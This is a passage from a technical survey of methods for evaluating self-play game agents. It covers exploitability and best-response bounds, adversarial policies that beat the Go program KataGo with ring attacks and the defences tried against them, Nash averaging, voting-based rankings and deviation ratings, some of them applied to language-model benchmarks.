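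Even equal budgets don't guarantee equally tight bounds. In Leduc, ABR found 86% of the random player's NashConv but 93% of the A2C agent's. The measured difference between the two was 0.39, about ten times the true difference of 0.04. With a slightly different pair of agents, the same error could reverse their ranking.

Any opponent's average winnings against a frozen agent are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, so the evaluator can play every earlier attacker against each new checkpoint and keep the highest score. This check takes little extra compute. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so the attacker that earned it should play a fresh set of games, and the evaluator should report the score from those.

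### Agents that don't punish weak play

An exploitability of 0 guarantees that an agent at least breaks even on average, but not that it wins much from a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that chooses each move with equal probability only breaks even on average against a player who always chooses rock, although paper would beat that player every time.

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, measured this gap in poker. They calculated what an equilibrium strategy wins from a range of deliberately flawed players, and what a best response would win from the same players. The results are in chips per hand, averaged over both seats:

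| Game and opponent | Equilibrium strategy wins | Best response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, "maniac" (bets too often) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn, always passes or folds | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Leduc, "nit" (plays too cautiously) | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Leduc, "maniac" | 0.37 | 2.37 |
| Leduc, random play | 0.66 | 2.38 |

They then trained an agent that reads the record of earlier hands against the same opponent and adjusts its play. Against the eight flawed Leduc players it met in training, it won an average of 1.10 per hand, compared with 0.41 for the equilibrium strategy and 1.53 for best responses. When they hid the record of earlier hands, its winnings fell to 0.54.

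Adapting to an opponent can make an agent easier to exploit. Always playing paper is the best response to the agent with the (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) mixture and wins 0.25 per game, but it has an exploitability of 1. Murgoci and colleagues report that their adaptive agent also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player. That is weak evidence that the agent is hard to exploit, because always playing rock also breaks even against the even mixture, despite having an exploitability of 1.

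The best measure depends on the opponents the agent will face. Exploitability is a good guide when opponents may study the agent and search for weaknesses. If the opponents are a known group of weak players, average winnings against that group are more informative.

### One losing line in chess or Go

Exploitability is also much less useful in games without hidden information or chance when the agent always makes the same move in the same position. If an opponent can beat such an agent once, it can win every time by repeating the same moves, so the agent is as exploitable as possible. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with a single losing line is then as exploitable as one that always resigns. During training, exploitability would stay at its maximum until the agent had no losing lines left.

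An alternative proposal is to measure how hard the weakness is to find, for example by how much training the attacker needs. The Go experiment gives this some support, since attacks took longer when the agent searched more. But the result also depends on the attacker's algorithm and starting point. By this measure, the chess agent would have seemed almost infinitely strong, because its attacker never won a game.

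Milec and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting exploitability only for games with hidden information. For tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Othello and Hex they use Glicko-2, a rating system similar to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. A rating can show gradual progress among agents that can all still be beaten by some line of play, but it again depends on the choice of opponents.

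## Highly rated Go programs that a trained opponent beats

KataGo, an open-source Go program, is the clearest test of what a very high self-play rating leaves out. It learned from about 57 million games against itself, its estimated rating is far above any human's, and anyone can train an opponent against it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., released in 2022 and later revised) describes an opponent trained this way, called an adversary. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet a novice could beat the adversary.

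### How strong KataGo is

KataGo's strength depends on how much it searches before each move, which researchers measure in visits (roughly, the number of positions the search examines). Wang and colleagues don't report a match between KataGo and top professionals. They estimate its rating through a chain of other programs:

1. ELF OpenGo, an older program, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. They assume that it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time. The best human had 3,845 points on the website goratings.org, so ELF gets at least 4,245.
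2. ELF's final version was about 150 points stronger, which makes 4,395.
3. An early KataGo network was slightly stronger than that version when both used 1,600 visits. They assume that the two would also be level at 80,000 visits, the setting ELF used against the professionals.
4. Cutting the early network's search from 80,000 visits to 1,600 costs it about 834 points.
5. The June 2022 network, the main target of the attack, won 27 of 3,200 games against the early network at 1,600 visits while using no search itself. That puts it another 823 points lower, at about 2,738, the level of a weak professional.
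6. With 512 visits, the June 2022 network gains about 1,762 points and reaches 4,500.

Wang and colleagues say that adding up these differences assumes Elo ratings are transitive at high levels of play. The starting point is also uncertain, because a 20–0 record is compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%. But KataGo's estimated rating at 512 visits is more than 600 points above the best human's, so moderate errors wouldn't change the conclusion that it is stronger than people at ordinary Go.

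### Training against a frozen program

The adversary learns an approximate best response, much as in the Go experiments of Timbers and colleagues:

1. Start with a small network with random weights. Evaluating a position with it takes about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network needs.
2. Play games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and train only on the adversary's own moves.
3. During the adversary's search, choose its moves with its own network and the replies with KataGo's network.
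4. Begin with an early, weak KataGo checkpoint. When the adversary wins often enough (50% of games at first, 75% later), switch to a stronger checkpoint or give KataGo more visits.

In step 4, the adversary starts with opponents it can learn to beat, which avoids the problem that probably made the attack on the chess agent fail. For step 3, the attackers must be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but they don't need its weights. Step 3 uses the replies KataGo would choose without search, so the adversary's search underestimates KataGo when KataGo does search. Simulating KataGo's full search would have taken too much compute.

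### Winning because KataGo passed

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. As in the Go attack by Timbers and colleagues, the computer's scoring rules left the dead stones on the board, so the adversary had more points.

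Critics suggested that KataGo was following human conventions, under which it would have won. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play, and that it had trained on the rules used in the games more often than on any other set. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of them.

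That answers the objection about the rules, but the weakness was still slight. KataGo stopped losing to this adversary once it used 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues also wrote a simple patch that prevents KataGo from passing while there are still useful moves on the board, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The patch barely changed KataGo's strength, but a new adversary learned to exploit it by setting up positions where the best move is to pass.

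### Winning by capturing stones

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched KataGo. The new adversary builds a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game under any scoring rules. KataGo's network typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. Wang and colleagues call this a cyclic attack, after the shape of the stones, but "ring attack" avoids confusion with cycles among strategies.

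Without the patch, the June 2022 network did no better:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, the adversary's average payoff is 0.946, which is a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability at that setting. Its win rate at 10 million visits is known less precisely, with a range of about 58% to 84% from 50 games. More search helps KataGo, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion.

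Training the adversary took 2,223 V100-days, about 14% of the compute Wang and colleagues estimate for KataGo, or 10% under a later, higher estimate. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much compute as KataGo, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot that was then the strongest on the KGS Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage that would let a professional beat any normal opponent. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other players have since used the attack against several more programs.

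The adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF, although it had trained only against KataGo. In a forum comment, Wang points out that winning 3.5% of games against the best human would imply a rating of about 3,245, which would place a player among the top 250 in the world.

### Is it really a cycle?

The claimed cycle is that the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and amateurs beat the adversary. The evidence is more direct for some of these links than for others.

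The 1,000 games at 4,096 visits show that the adversary beats KataGo. The evidence that KataGo beats strong humans comes from the chain of rating estimates above and from the KGS server, where versions without search rank alongside top European players. Pelrine's results show that KataGo's advantage holds only against people who don't use the ring attack.

A Go novice on Wang and colleagues' team beat the adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary also played over 2,300 games in a month on the KGS Go server, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's grade. GNU Go, one of the weak programs used earlier as an anchor, ranks higher, at 10 or 11 kyu. The adversary was at a disadvantage against people because its search assumed they would reply like KataGo. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a better model of its opponents wouldn't have helped much, but they didn't test this.

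The novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo would undoubtedly beat the novice, so the three form a cycle. If we rated the adversary only by its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, it would be about 620 Elo points above KataGo, or over 5,100 on the human scale. Based on its games against people, it would rank below GNU Go.

The spinning-top hypothesis predicts few cycles among the strongest players. This cycle is compatible with that prediction if KataGo, despite its rating, is still far from the top of the game. The adversary and the novice are both weak at ordinary Go, and Nash clustering would put them in the same cluster as KataGo.

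### Defences that stopped only known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with ring-shaped groups. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 6% of its games even when KataGo didn't search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 V100-days, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Its win rate against the June 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%.

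Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. The table includes the 2023 result for comparison. The last column gives the adversary's total training compute, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the compute used for the defended program.

| Defended program | Visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute |
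|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All the adversaries in the table use ring attacks. Another adversary found a different weakness in the December 2023 network and won 91% of games at 512 visits. It sets up positions in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. This attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

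In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the attacks on the December 2023 network to the program's training data. Against the May 2024 network, the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the two-stone attack's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91% to 0%. But after another 293 V100-days of training, an older ring adversary became the one that won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. That training took less than 1% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network.

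Tseng and colleagues also tried repeated rounds of defence. In each round, they trained the defended network on a mixture of self-play (82% of games) and games against the latest adversary (18%), then trained a new adversary against the result. After nine rounds, the network beat every earlier adversary but still lost 42% of its games to the last one at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, not used in those rounds, won 81% of its games at 512 visits with 5% of the defended network's compute. It won 4% at 4,096 visits, so the training had made attacks harder when the program searched more.

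The defence also made the network weaker at ordinary Go. The June 2022 network that it started from won 66% of games against the defended network when both used the same amount of search, a lead of about 115 Elo points. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, which limited the number of rounds.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With 32,768 visits, the new program played at about the level of top professionals and won two of three games against professionals. It still lost 78% of its games to an adversary retrained against it. The 467% in the table is high because the retraining started from the original adversary, which had taken 2,223 V100-days to train, while the transformer had trained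 for only 563. The retraining alone took less compute than training the transformer.

### Why the network misjudges rings

A group of stones survives as long as it has liberties, the empty points next to it. In the forum thread *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a commenter whom Tseng and colleagues identify as KataGo's developer suggests that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to neighbouring stone. In a ring of stones, the information would return to where it started and the network would count the same liberties again, so the group would look safe. He estimates that this method would work in more than 99.9% of cases and says he is more than 70% confident in the general explanation.

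On another forum, in the thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a poster objected that claims like this are guesses, because nobody had found such a rule inside the network. Wang and colleagues have some evidence from inside it. When they changed the colour of one stone to break a ring, leaving the rest of the position almost unchanged, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. In one late layer, the largest differences were in a few channels, and training on ring positions changed the same channels. This shows that the network treats rings differently, but not that it counts liberties twice.

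The transformer's losses make it unlikely that convolution is the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely remaining cause, because an agent that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions that expose its errors. If both players misjudge rings, neither gains by building one, so training provides little signal for correcting the mistake. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it.

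### Work since 2024

KataGo's developer continued to work on blind spots in 2025. The project's *Extra Networks* page offers a network from outside the main training run that, as of April 2025, was probably as strong as the official ones or slightly stronger "in normal games". According to the page, this network may not keep up with fixes for blind spots. Two networks with similar ratings can therefore differ in how easy they are to attack.

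A recent major release of KataGo added support for transformers. The 2024 experiment suggests that changing the architecture alone will not stop ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues also cite another group's hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network, which resisted ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable. The latest network in their own adversary tests was the May 2024 one, so the tests provide no direct evidence about later networks.

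Some researchers are looking for ways to find such failures with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for a varied set of situations in which a given agent plays badly. It doesn't train a new opponent, which was the most computationally demanding part of the KataGo attacks. A trained adversary reaches the positions it exploits through actual play, but a position found by search may be one that no opponent could bring about in a real game, which would make it matter less.

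### A narrow blind spot or a limited rating?

For someone who uses KataGo to analyse normal games, it is mostly right to say that the program has a few unusual blind spots that hardly affect its strength. Players had used it for years without discovering the ring attack, and ring-shaped groups are rare in ordinary games. Nearly all the successful attacks on the later networks exploit the same error. In the thread *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer says that the attacks on the transformer and on the nine-round network are also ring attacks.

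The other reading is that KataGo's rating measured its strength only against the kinds of opponent it had played. Opponents that are free to look for weaknesses provide stronger evidence for this. Rings are rare in self-play because neither side tries to create them, but an adversary can create one in almost every game. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that their adversary lost, and in all ten it had built a ring or come within one stone of completing one. KataGo won these games because the adversary missed its chance to capture or failed to complete the encirclement.

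The two readings also differ on whether a repair should last. If the blind spot were narrow, so that an attacker had few ways to exploit it, training on examples of the attack should have closed it. Each round of training stopped the known attacks, but retrained adversaries then found new kinds of ring that still worked. Tseng and colleagues note that an amateur could defend against all these variants by capturing the small group inside the ring in time.

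The May 2024 network was the strongest KataGo had produced with its architecture, yet the adversary trained against it won 56% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 35% against the December 2023 network. Some gap is expected because this adversary had trained against the newer network. The adversary trained against the older network won only 27% of its games against that network, despite more retraining. Tseng and colleagues guess that its long series of training opponents slowed it down and that it happened to find a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. They don't think the older network was harder to exploit. There is no sign in these results that KataGo became less exploitable as its rating rose.

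## Nash averaging: scoring agents against an equilibrium mixture

The adversaries that beat KataGo came from outside the pools that produced its ratings, and training them took a lot of computation. Nash averaging uses a fixed group of agents and their results against each other, without searching for new opponents. It computes an equilibrium to set how much each agent counts as an opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed it in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* because Elo ratings and plain averages change when somebody adds copies of an agent to the pool.

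### From win rates to scores

The method has four steps:

1. Play every agent against every other and write the results as log-odds, so that A(v, w) is the log-odds of v beating w.
2. Treat this table as a game in its own right. Two players each choose an agent, or a mixture of agents, and the first player receives the log-odds of its agent against the other player's agent. This is the meta-game.
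3. Find a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game, which gives every agent w a weight p(w). If there are several, take the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p(w) ln p(w), a measure of how evenly the weight spreads over the agents.
4. Score each agent by its average log-odds against the equilibrium mixture. This is its Nash average:

n(v) = the sum over w of A(v, w) × p(w).

The meta-game is symmetric and zero-sum, so its value is 0. No agent therefore beats an equilibrium mixture on average, which means that no Nash average is above 0. The average of these scores, weighted by the mixture, is the mixture's payoff against itself, which is also 0. Every agent with positive weight must therefore score exactly 0, while agents without weight score 0 or less.

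Step 3 always gives a single answer. A mixture halfway between two equilibria is also an equilibrium, because the conditions n(v) ≤ 0 still hold after averaging. If the two equilibria are different, the halfway mixture has higher entropy than the average of their entropies, so they can't both have the maximum entropy.

### Copies of the same agent

The first four checkpoints of Run A play rock, paper, scissors and rock, so the fourth is a copy of the first. The plain average in this table is the mean of each checkpoint's row of log-odds, counting 0 for the checkpoint against itself.

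| Checkpoint, Run A | Plain average | Equilibrium weight | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rock) | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 2 (paper) | +0.549 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 (scissors) | −0.549 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 (rock) | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

As with Elo, the second rock raises paper's plain average and lowers that of scissors. The equilibrium gives each style a total weight of 1/3. Rock's third could be split between the two rocks in any proportion, and the entropy rule splits it equally. With these weights, paper's score is 2.197 × (1/6 + 1/6 − 1/3) = 0.

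Balduzzi and colleagues use the same table of win rates to show how copies distort Elo. They report ratings of +63 and −63 for the agents in the positions of paper and scissors, but the ratings that satisfy their row-sum condition are +72 and −72, as in the earlier round robin.

Copies of an agent also distort Elo when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson et al., 2023) gives an example with three agents: A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A beats C only about 63% of the time, because both ratings now depend mostly on games against B. Nash averaging puts all the weight on A, so B scores −0.20 and C scores −2.20 however many copies of B there are.

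To prove this invariance, we start with any equilibrium of the original pool, add a copy of one agent and divide that agent's weight between the two. Every agent's expected result stays the same, so the new mixture is also an equilibrium. Conversely, merging the copies' weights in any equilibrium of the larger pool gives an equilibrium of the smaller pool.

This is enough when the original pool has only one equilibrium. When it has several, the entropy rule can pick a different one after somebody copies an agent, which the proof fails to cover. Suppose X and Y are even with each other, X beats Z with log-odds of 1 (73%), and Y beats Z with log-odds of 3 (95%). Any mixture of X and Y is an equilibrium. The entropy rule picks half of each, and Z scores −2. If somebody adds a copy of Y, the most even mixture gives 1/3 each to X, Y and the copy, and Z's score falls to −2.33. Only the scores of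 agents outside the equilibrium can change in this way. Exact ties at the top are rare in Go but normal in a game like tic-tac-toe, where all competent players draw with each other.

### Nearly even pairings

When the log-odds are exact differences of ratings, the equilibrium puts all its weight on the highest-rated agent, or spreads it evenly if several tie for the top. An agent's Nash average is then its rating minus the top rating. In Run B, the first four checkpoints have Nash averages of −6.592, −4.394, −2.197 and 0.

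At the other extreme, every row of the table averages 0, as it does for the first three checkpoints of Run A. All the agents then receive equal weight and score 0. Balduzzi and colleagues prove both results as evidence that the method is interpretable. There is no general formula for the cases in between, but they work out one family of examples with three agents, in which ε sets the strength of an ordinary ranking on top of a cycle:

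- Agent 1 against agent 2 has log-odds of 1 + ε.
- Agent 2 against agent 3 has log-odds of 1 + ε.
- Agent 1 against agent 3 has log-odds of −1 + 2ε.

As long as ε is at most 1/2, agent 3 at least breaks even against agent 1. The equilibrium weights on agents 1, 2 and 3 are then (1 + ε)/3, (1 − 2ε)/3 and (1 + ε)/3, and all three agents score 0. When ε = 0.4, agent 1 wins 80% of its games against agent 2 and 45% against agent 3. Its average win rate against the other two is 63%, compared with 50% for agent 2 and 37% for agent 3. Nash averaging still scores them equally because a player who always chose agent 1 would lose, on average, to one who chose agent 3. But someone who expects to meet all three equally often would do best with agent 1.

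Once ε is above 1/2, agent 1 beats both of the others and gets all the weight. The scores become 0, −(1 + ε) and 1 − 2ε. If ε rises from 0.49 to 0.51, agent 3's chance of beating agent 1 falls from 50.5% to 49.5%. Agent 2's results against both of them hardly change, but its score falls from 0 to −1.51. An evaluator would need about 10,000 games between agents 1 and 3 for the one-point difference in win probability to be twice its standard error.

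Balduzzi and colleagues prove a form of continuity that they call "quite weak". If every entry of the measured table is within ε of the true log-odds, then no agent gains more than ε on average, in the true table, against the equilibrium calculated from the measured table. The mixture is therefore still hard to beat, but the theorem does not limit how far the weights or the scores can move.

### Win rates of 0 and 1

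If one agent wins every game against another, as one AlphaGo version did against Zen in the earlier Go results, the log-odds are infinite and the calculation fails.

A common statistical fix is to add half a win to each side. A 100–0 record then gives log-odds of 5.30 and a 400–0 record gives 6.69, so the score depends partly on how many games the evaluator played. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi and colleagues also allow the table to hold the win probability minus one half, which is always finite.

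The log-odds and win-probability scales can rank agents differently. Suppose a new agent joins the three styles of Run A, and it beats rock and paper 80% of the time but loses to scissors 99% of the time. Against the even mixture of the three styles it wins 54% of its games, while rock, paper and scissors each win 50%. But its average log-odds against that mixture are (1.386 + 1.386 − 4.595)/3 = −0.61, because the log-odds scale weights a 99% loss rate heavily. On that scale, the new agent gets no weight and a worse score than the three styles. On the win-probability scale, it beats their mixture, so the mixture is no longer an equilibrium.

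### Why the scores don't form a progress curve

The highest Nash average in any pool is 0, so plotting it after each new checkpoint would give a flat line for both Run A and Run B.

The scores of earlier checkpoints also change as the pool grows. In Run B, the first checkpoint scores 0 on its own, −2.197 when the second joins, −4.394 after the third and −6.592 after the fourth. In Run A, the first checkpoint, rock, scores 0, then −2.197 when paper joins, then 0 again when scissors joins. With only rock and paper in the pool, paper looks like simple progress. Balduzzi and colleagues warn in *Open-ended Learning* that an agent that seems simply inferior may belong to a cycle that the population shows only in part.

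After training finishes, an evaluator can score all the checkpoints against one equilibrium. For ten checkpoints, Run B gives a straight line from −19.8 to 0, with the same shape as its Elo curve, and Run A gives 0 throughout. These curves distinguish the two runs, but an eleventh checkpoint that beat all the others would get all the equilibrium's weight, and each earlier checkpoint's score would become its log-odds against the new one. A new checkpoint that completed a hidden cycle could instead raise old checkpoints' scores back to 0.

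### Comparing whole populations

In a cyclic game, it can make more sense to ask whether a group of agents has improved. Balduzzi and colleagues define relative population performance in *Open-ended Learning* for this purpose. Take two populations, P and Q. One player chooses an agent from P, the other chooses one from Q, and A(i, j) is the result of agent i against agent j. If p and q are the equilibrium weights of this game, the performance of P relative to Q is

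v(P, Q) = the sum over i in P and j in Q of A(i, j) × p(i) × q(j).

The relative performance v(P, Q) of two populations is the value of a zero-sum game in which one player chooses an agent from P, the other chooses an agent from Q, and the payoff is the log-odds that P's agent wins. The value is the same for every equilibrium, so no entropy rule is needed to select one. If the log-odds are differences of ratings, v(P, Q) is the rating of P's best agent minus that of Q's best agent. If mixtures of agents in Q can reproduce everything that the agents in P can do, as when Q is P with agents added, then v(P, Q) is at most 0, and Q does at least as well as P against any third population. This is because the player choosing from Q has all of P's options and perhaps more, and extra options can't lower the value of a zero-sum game for the player who has them.

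This does give a progress curve if the reference population stays fixed. In the table below, P contains all the checkpoints up to a given point. The reference population is rock, paper and scissors for Run A and the ten checkpoints for Run B.

| Checkpoints in P | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.197 | −19.775 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.732 | −17.578 |
| 1 to 3 | 0 | −15.381 |
| 1 to 4 | 0 | −13.183 |

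Run A makes real progress over its first three checkpoints, because each adds a style that the collection lacked. With only rock and paper available, the best mixture is one-third rock and two-thirds paper, which still loses 0.732 on average to a player who can also use scissors. Later checkpoints add nothing.

The curve for a growing collection of checkpoints can't fall, even if the latest agent has become worse. It measures the whole collection, so it matters mainly to someone willing to choose among the checkpoints at random according to the equilibrium weights.

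Two populations can also tie even though their abilities differ greatly. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of several rock-paper-scissors populations, where the winning matchups are nearly certain in some and only slightly favourable in others. Each contains the same unbeatable mixture, so any two of them have a relative performance of 0. But against an opponent who only plays rock, paper wins more often if it comes from a population with more decisive matchups. Exploitability has the same limitation, since it doesn't measure how well an agent punishes weak play.

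Balduzzi and colleagues used the measure to compare training methods on two games about allocating resources, one of them a version of Blotto. Naive self-play did worst in both when they counted only its final agent. When they counted every agent it had produced along the way, it slightly outperformed two of the three methods that build populations in Blotto, but it was still the worst in the other game, by a smaller margin. Some of what self-play seemed to lack was therefore already in its earlier checkpoints.

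### What the equilibrium leaves out

Only agents with positive weight count as opponents. In Run B, results among the first nine checkpoints don't affect any agent's score. Two agents that lose to the top agent equally often get the same score, even if one of them always beats the other.

This selectivity has drawn more criticism in a second use of Nash averaging, where Balduzzi and colleagues score agents on a set of tasks. One player chooses an agent, the other chooses a task, and the table holds the agent's score on the task. The task player gains when the agent does badly, so the equilibrium gives more weight to tasks that expose the agents' weaknesses. They applied this to 20 agents on 54 Atari video games and found that a human player tied with the best programs. They took this as a sign that the usual set of games contains too many that suit current programs.

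Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to eight Atari agents and 54 games. Assault, Boxing, Breakout and Venture received all the weight, so results on the other 50 games didn't count toward the scores, and four agents tied for first place. When they added a random player and a human, the human replaced one of the four agents in the tie, and Breakout was the only one of the original four games to keep any weight. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, two tasks received all the weight. The web-shopping task had 86.5% of it and was the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first, so GPT-4 tied with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

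Scores on different tasks also have to be comparable. Without rescaling, the Atari equilibrium would put all its weight on the game Skiing, where every agent scores below −10,000. A table of results between checkpoints that play each other doesn't have this problem because all its entries are on the same scale.

Balduzzi and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the method is "only as good as the data" and that it takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to want other weights. Lanctot and colleagues trace the loss of control to invariance. In an ordinary average, a user can double a task's weight by including it twice, but this has no effect when the method's scores are invariant to duplicate tasks.

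For self-play, the dependence on the supplied agents is the more serious problem, since evaluators rarely want to weight particular checkpoints. KataGo's score changes with the pool even when its play stays the same. It scores 0 in any pool of ordinary Go programs that it dominates, but −3.58 in a pool containing only KataGo at 4,096 visits and the adversary that beat it in 97.3% of games. If the novice who beat the adversary joins them, the three form a cycle and all score 0.

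### Votes instead of scores

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating evaluation as an election. Each task is a voter that ranks the agents. When agents play each other directly, each game is a vote for its winner. The vote margin of agent x over agent y is the number of votes that rank x above y minus the number that rank y above x. They recommend maximal lotteries, a rule that finds an equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are the vote margins. To get a full ranking, they remove the agents with positive weight in the equilibrium and solve the game again for the rest, much as in Nash clustering.

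Adding copies of an agent doesn't affect this rule, but adding copies of a task does, so the user can set the importance of each task. Tasks don't need a common scale because only the order of the agents matters, but this also means that a narrow win on a task counts as much as a huge one. On the Atari results, all nine voting rules that Lanctot and colleagues tried put the same agent first, and adding the random player and the human barely changed the order of the original eight.

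For checkpoints, this method is close to Nash averaging. If every pair plays n games, the vote margin is wins minus losses, or n times the average payoff. The maximal lottery is then the equilibrium of the payoff table, whose entries are always finite. If some pairs play more games than others, the equilibrium of the raw margins again depends on the match schedule. Suppose rock and paper play each other twice as often as the other pairs in Run A. The equilibrium then gives scissors a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/3, because paper's larger margin over rock raises its payoff, and a higher weight on scissors is needed to offset that. Dividing each margin by the number of games that pair played removes the effect.

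Voting also works where a payoff table would be too large to build. Lanctot and colleagues tested voting rules on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation, played by 52,958 people. A table covering every combination of players would need more than 10^32 entries. For each of 50 random splits, they ranked players using all but 3,000 of the games and checked the rankings against those 3,000. The Copeland rule, which counts how many opponents a player beats by majority, ordered the players better than Elo did, while Borda, another well-known rule, did worse.

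An older alternative, α-Rank (2019), rates a strategy by its weight rather than its expected result. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the weights come from the stationary distribution of a dynamical system that moves between sets of pure strategies. This distribution gives the long-run share of time that the system spends in each state.

### Several players and near-copies

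Nash averaging applies only to two-player zero-sum games. With more players, or payoffs that don't cancel, different equilibria can give the players different payoffs, and finding even one can take too much computation. Marris and colleagues use a looser concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a combination of choices, one for each player, from a known distribution. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. A strategy's deviation rating is the average gain from switching to it, so it is never above 0. The calculation runs as follows:

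1. Find the distribution that makes the largest gain from switching, over all players and strategies, as small as possible.
2. Fix the ratings of the strategies that hold the largest gain at that level.
3. Repeat the search for the remaining strategies until all have ratings.

Each round is a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem, and the deviation ratings are unique without an entropy rule. Marris and colleagues prove that adding copies of an agent doesn't change them. They also state that in two-player zero-sum games the ratings equal Nash averages up to a constant. This is true for Run A and Run B, but not always for agents outside the equilibrium. In the example with X, Y and Z, the deviation rating of Z is −3, with or without a copy of Y, while its Nash average is −2 or −2.33.

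To see whether better ratings lead to better agents, Marris and colleagues simulated a simple development process. They started with eight random strategies per player, then repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random strategies. In a zero-sum game, both plain averages and deviation ratings brought the population closer to equilibrium. In a game that wasn't zero-sum, only deviation ratings did. The experiment gives little reason to expect that deviation ratings would improve on plain averages in the two-player zero-sum games typical of self-play.

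They also rated language models on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, by treating the evaluation as a game in which two players each choose a model and a third chooses the task. Four models tied for first place, each strong on a different task.

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) also uses a three-player game, in which the third player chooses a prompt and gets a higher payoff when that prompt separates the two models. It replaces ordinary entropy with a version that treats strategies as similar if they get similar results, so copies together count as one strategy. The guarantee covers only exact copies, and neighbouring checkpoints in self-play are usually near-copies, but Liu and colleagues report that near-copies change the rankings gradually.

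Liu and colleagues tested the method on 17 models and 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which the top-ranked model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. Its Elo ranking had dropped sharply by 250 extra prompts, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged the models' answers, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading the rankings as an objective assessment, though the equilibrium ranking's stability doesn't depend on the judge being fair.

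Liu and colleagues also simulated developers who keep adding whichever new model has the highest rating. Each model had a list of skills, and each prompt tested some of them. When the developers used Elo ratings, the models specialised in the skills that were most common among the prompts, whereas with equilibrium ratings the focus moved from skill to skill. The simulation included no real models, but it shows how an Elo rating can rise steadily while the range of abilities narrows.

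### Ranking with a limited number of games

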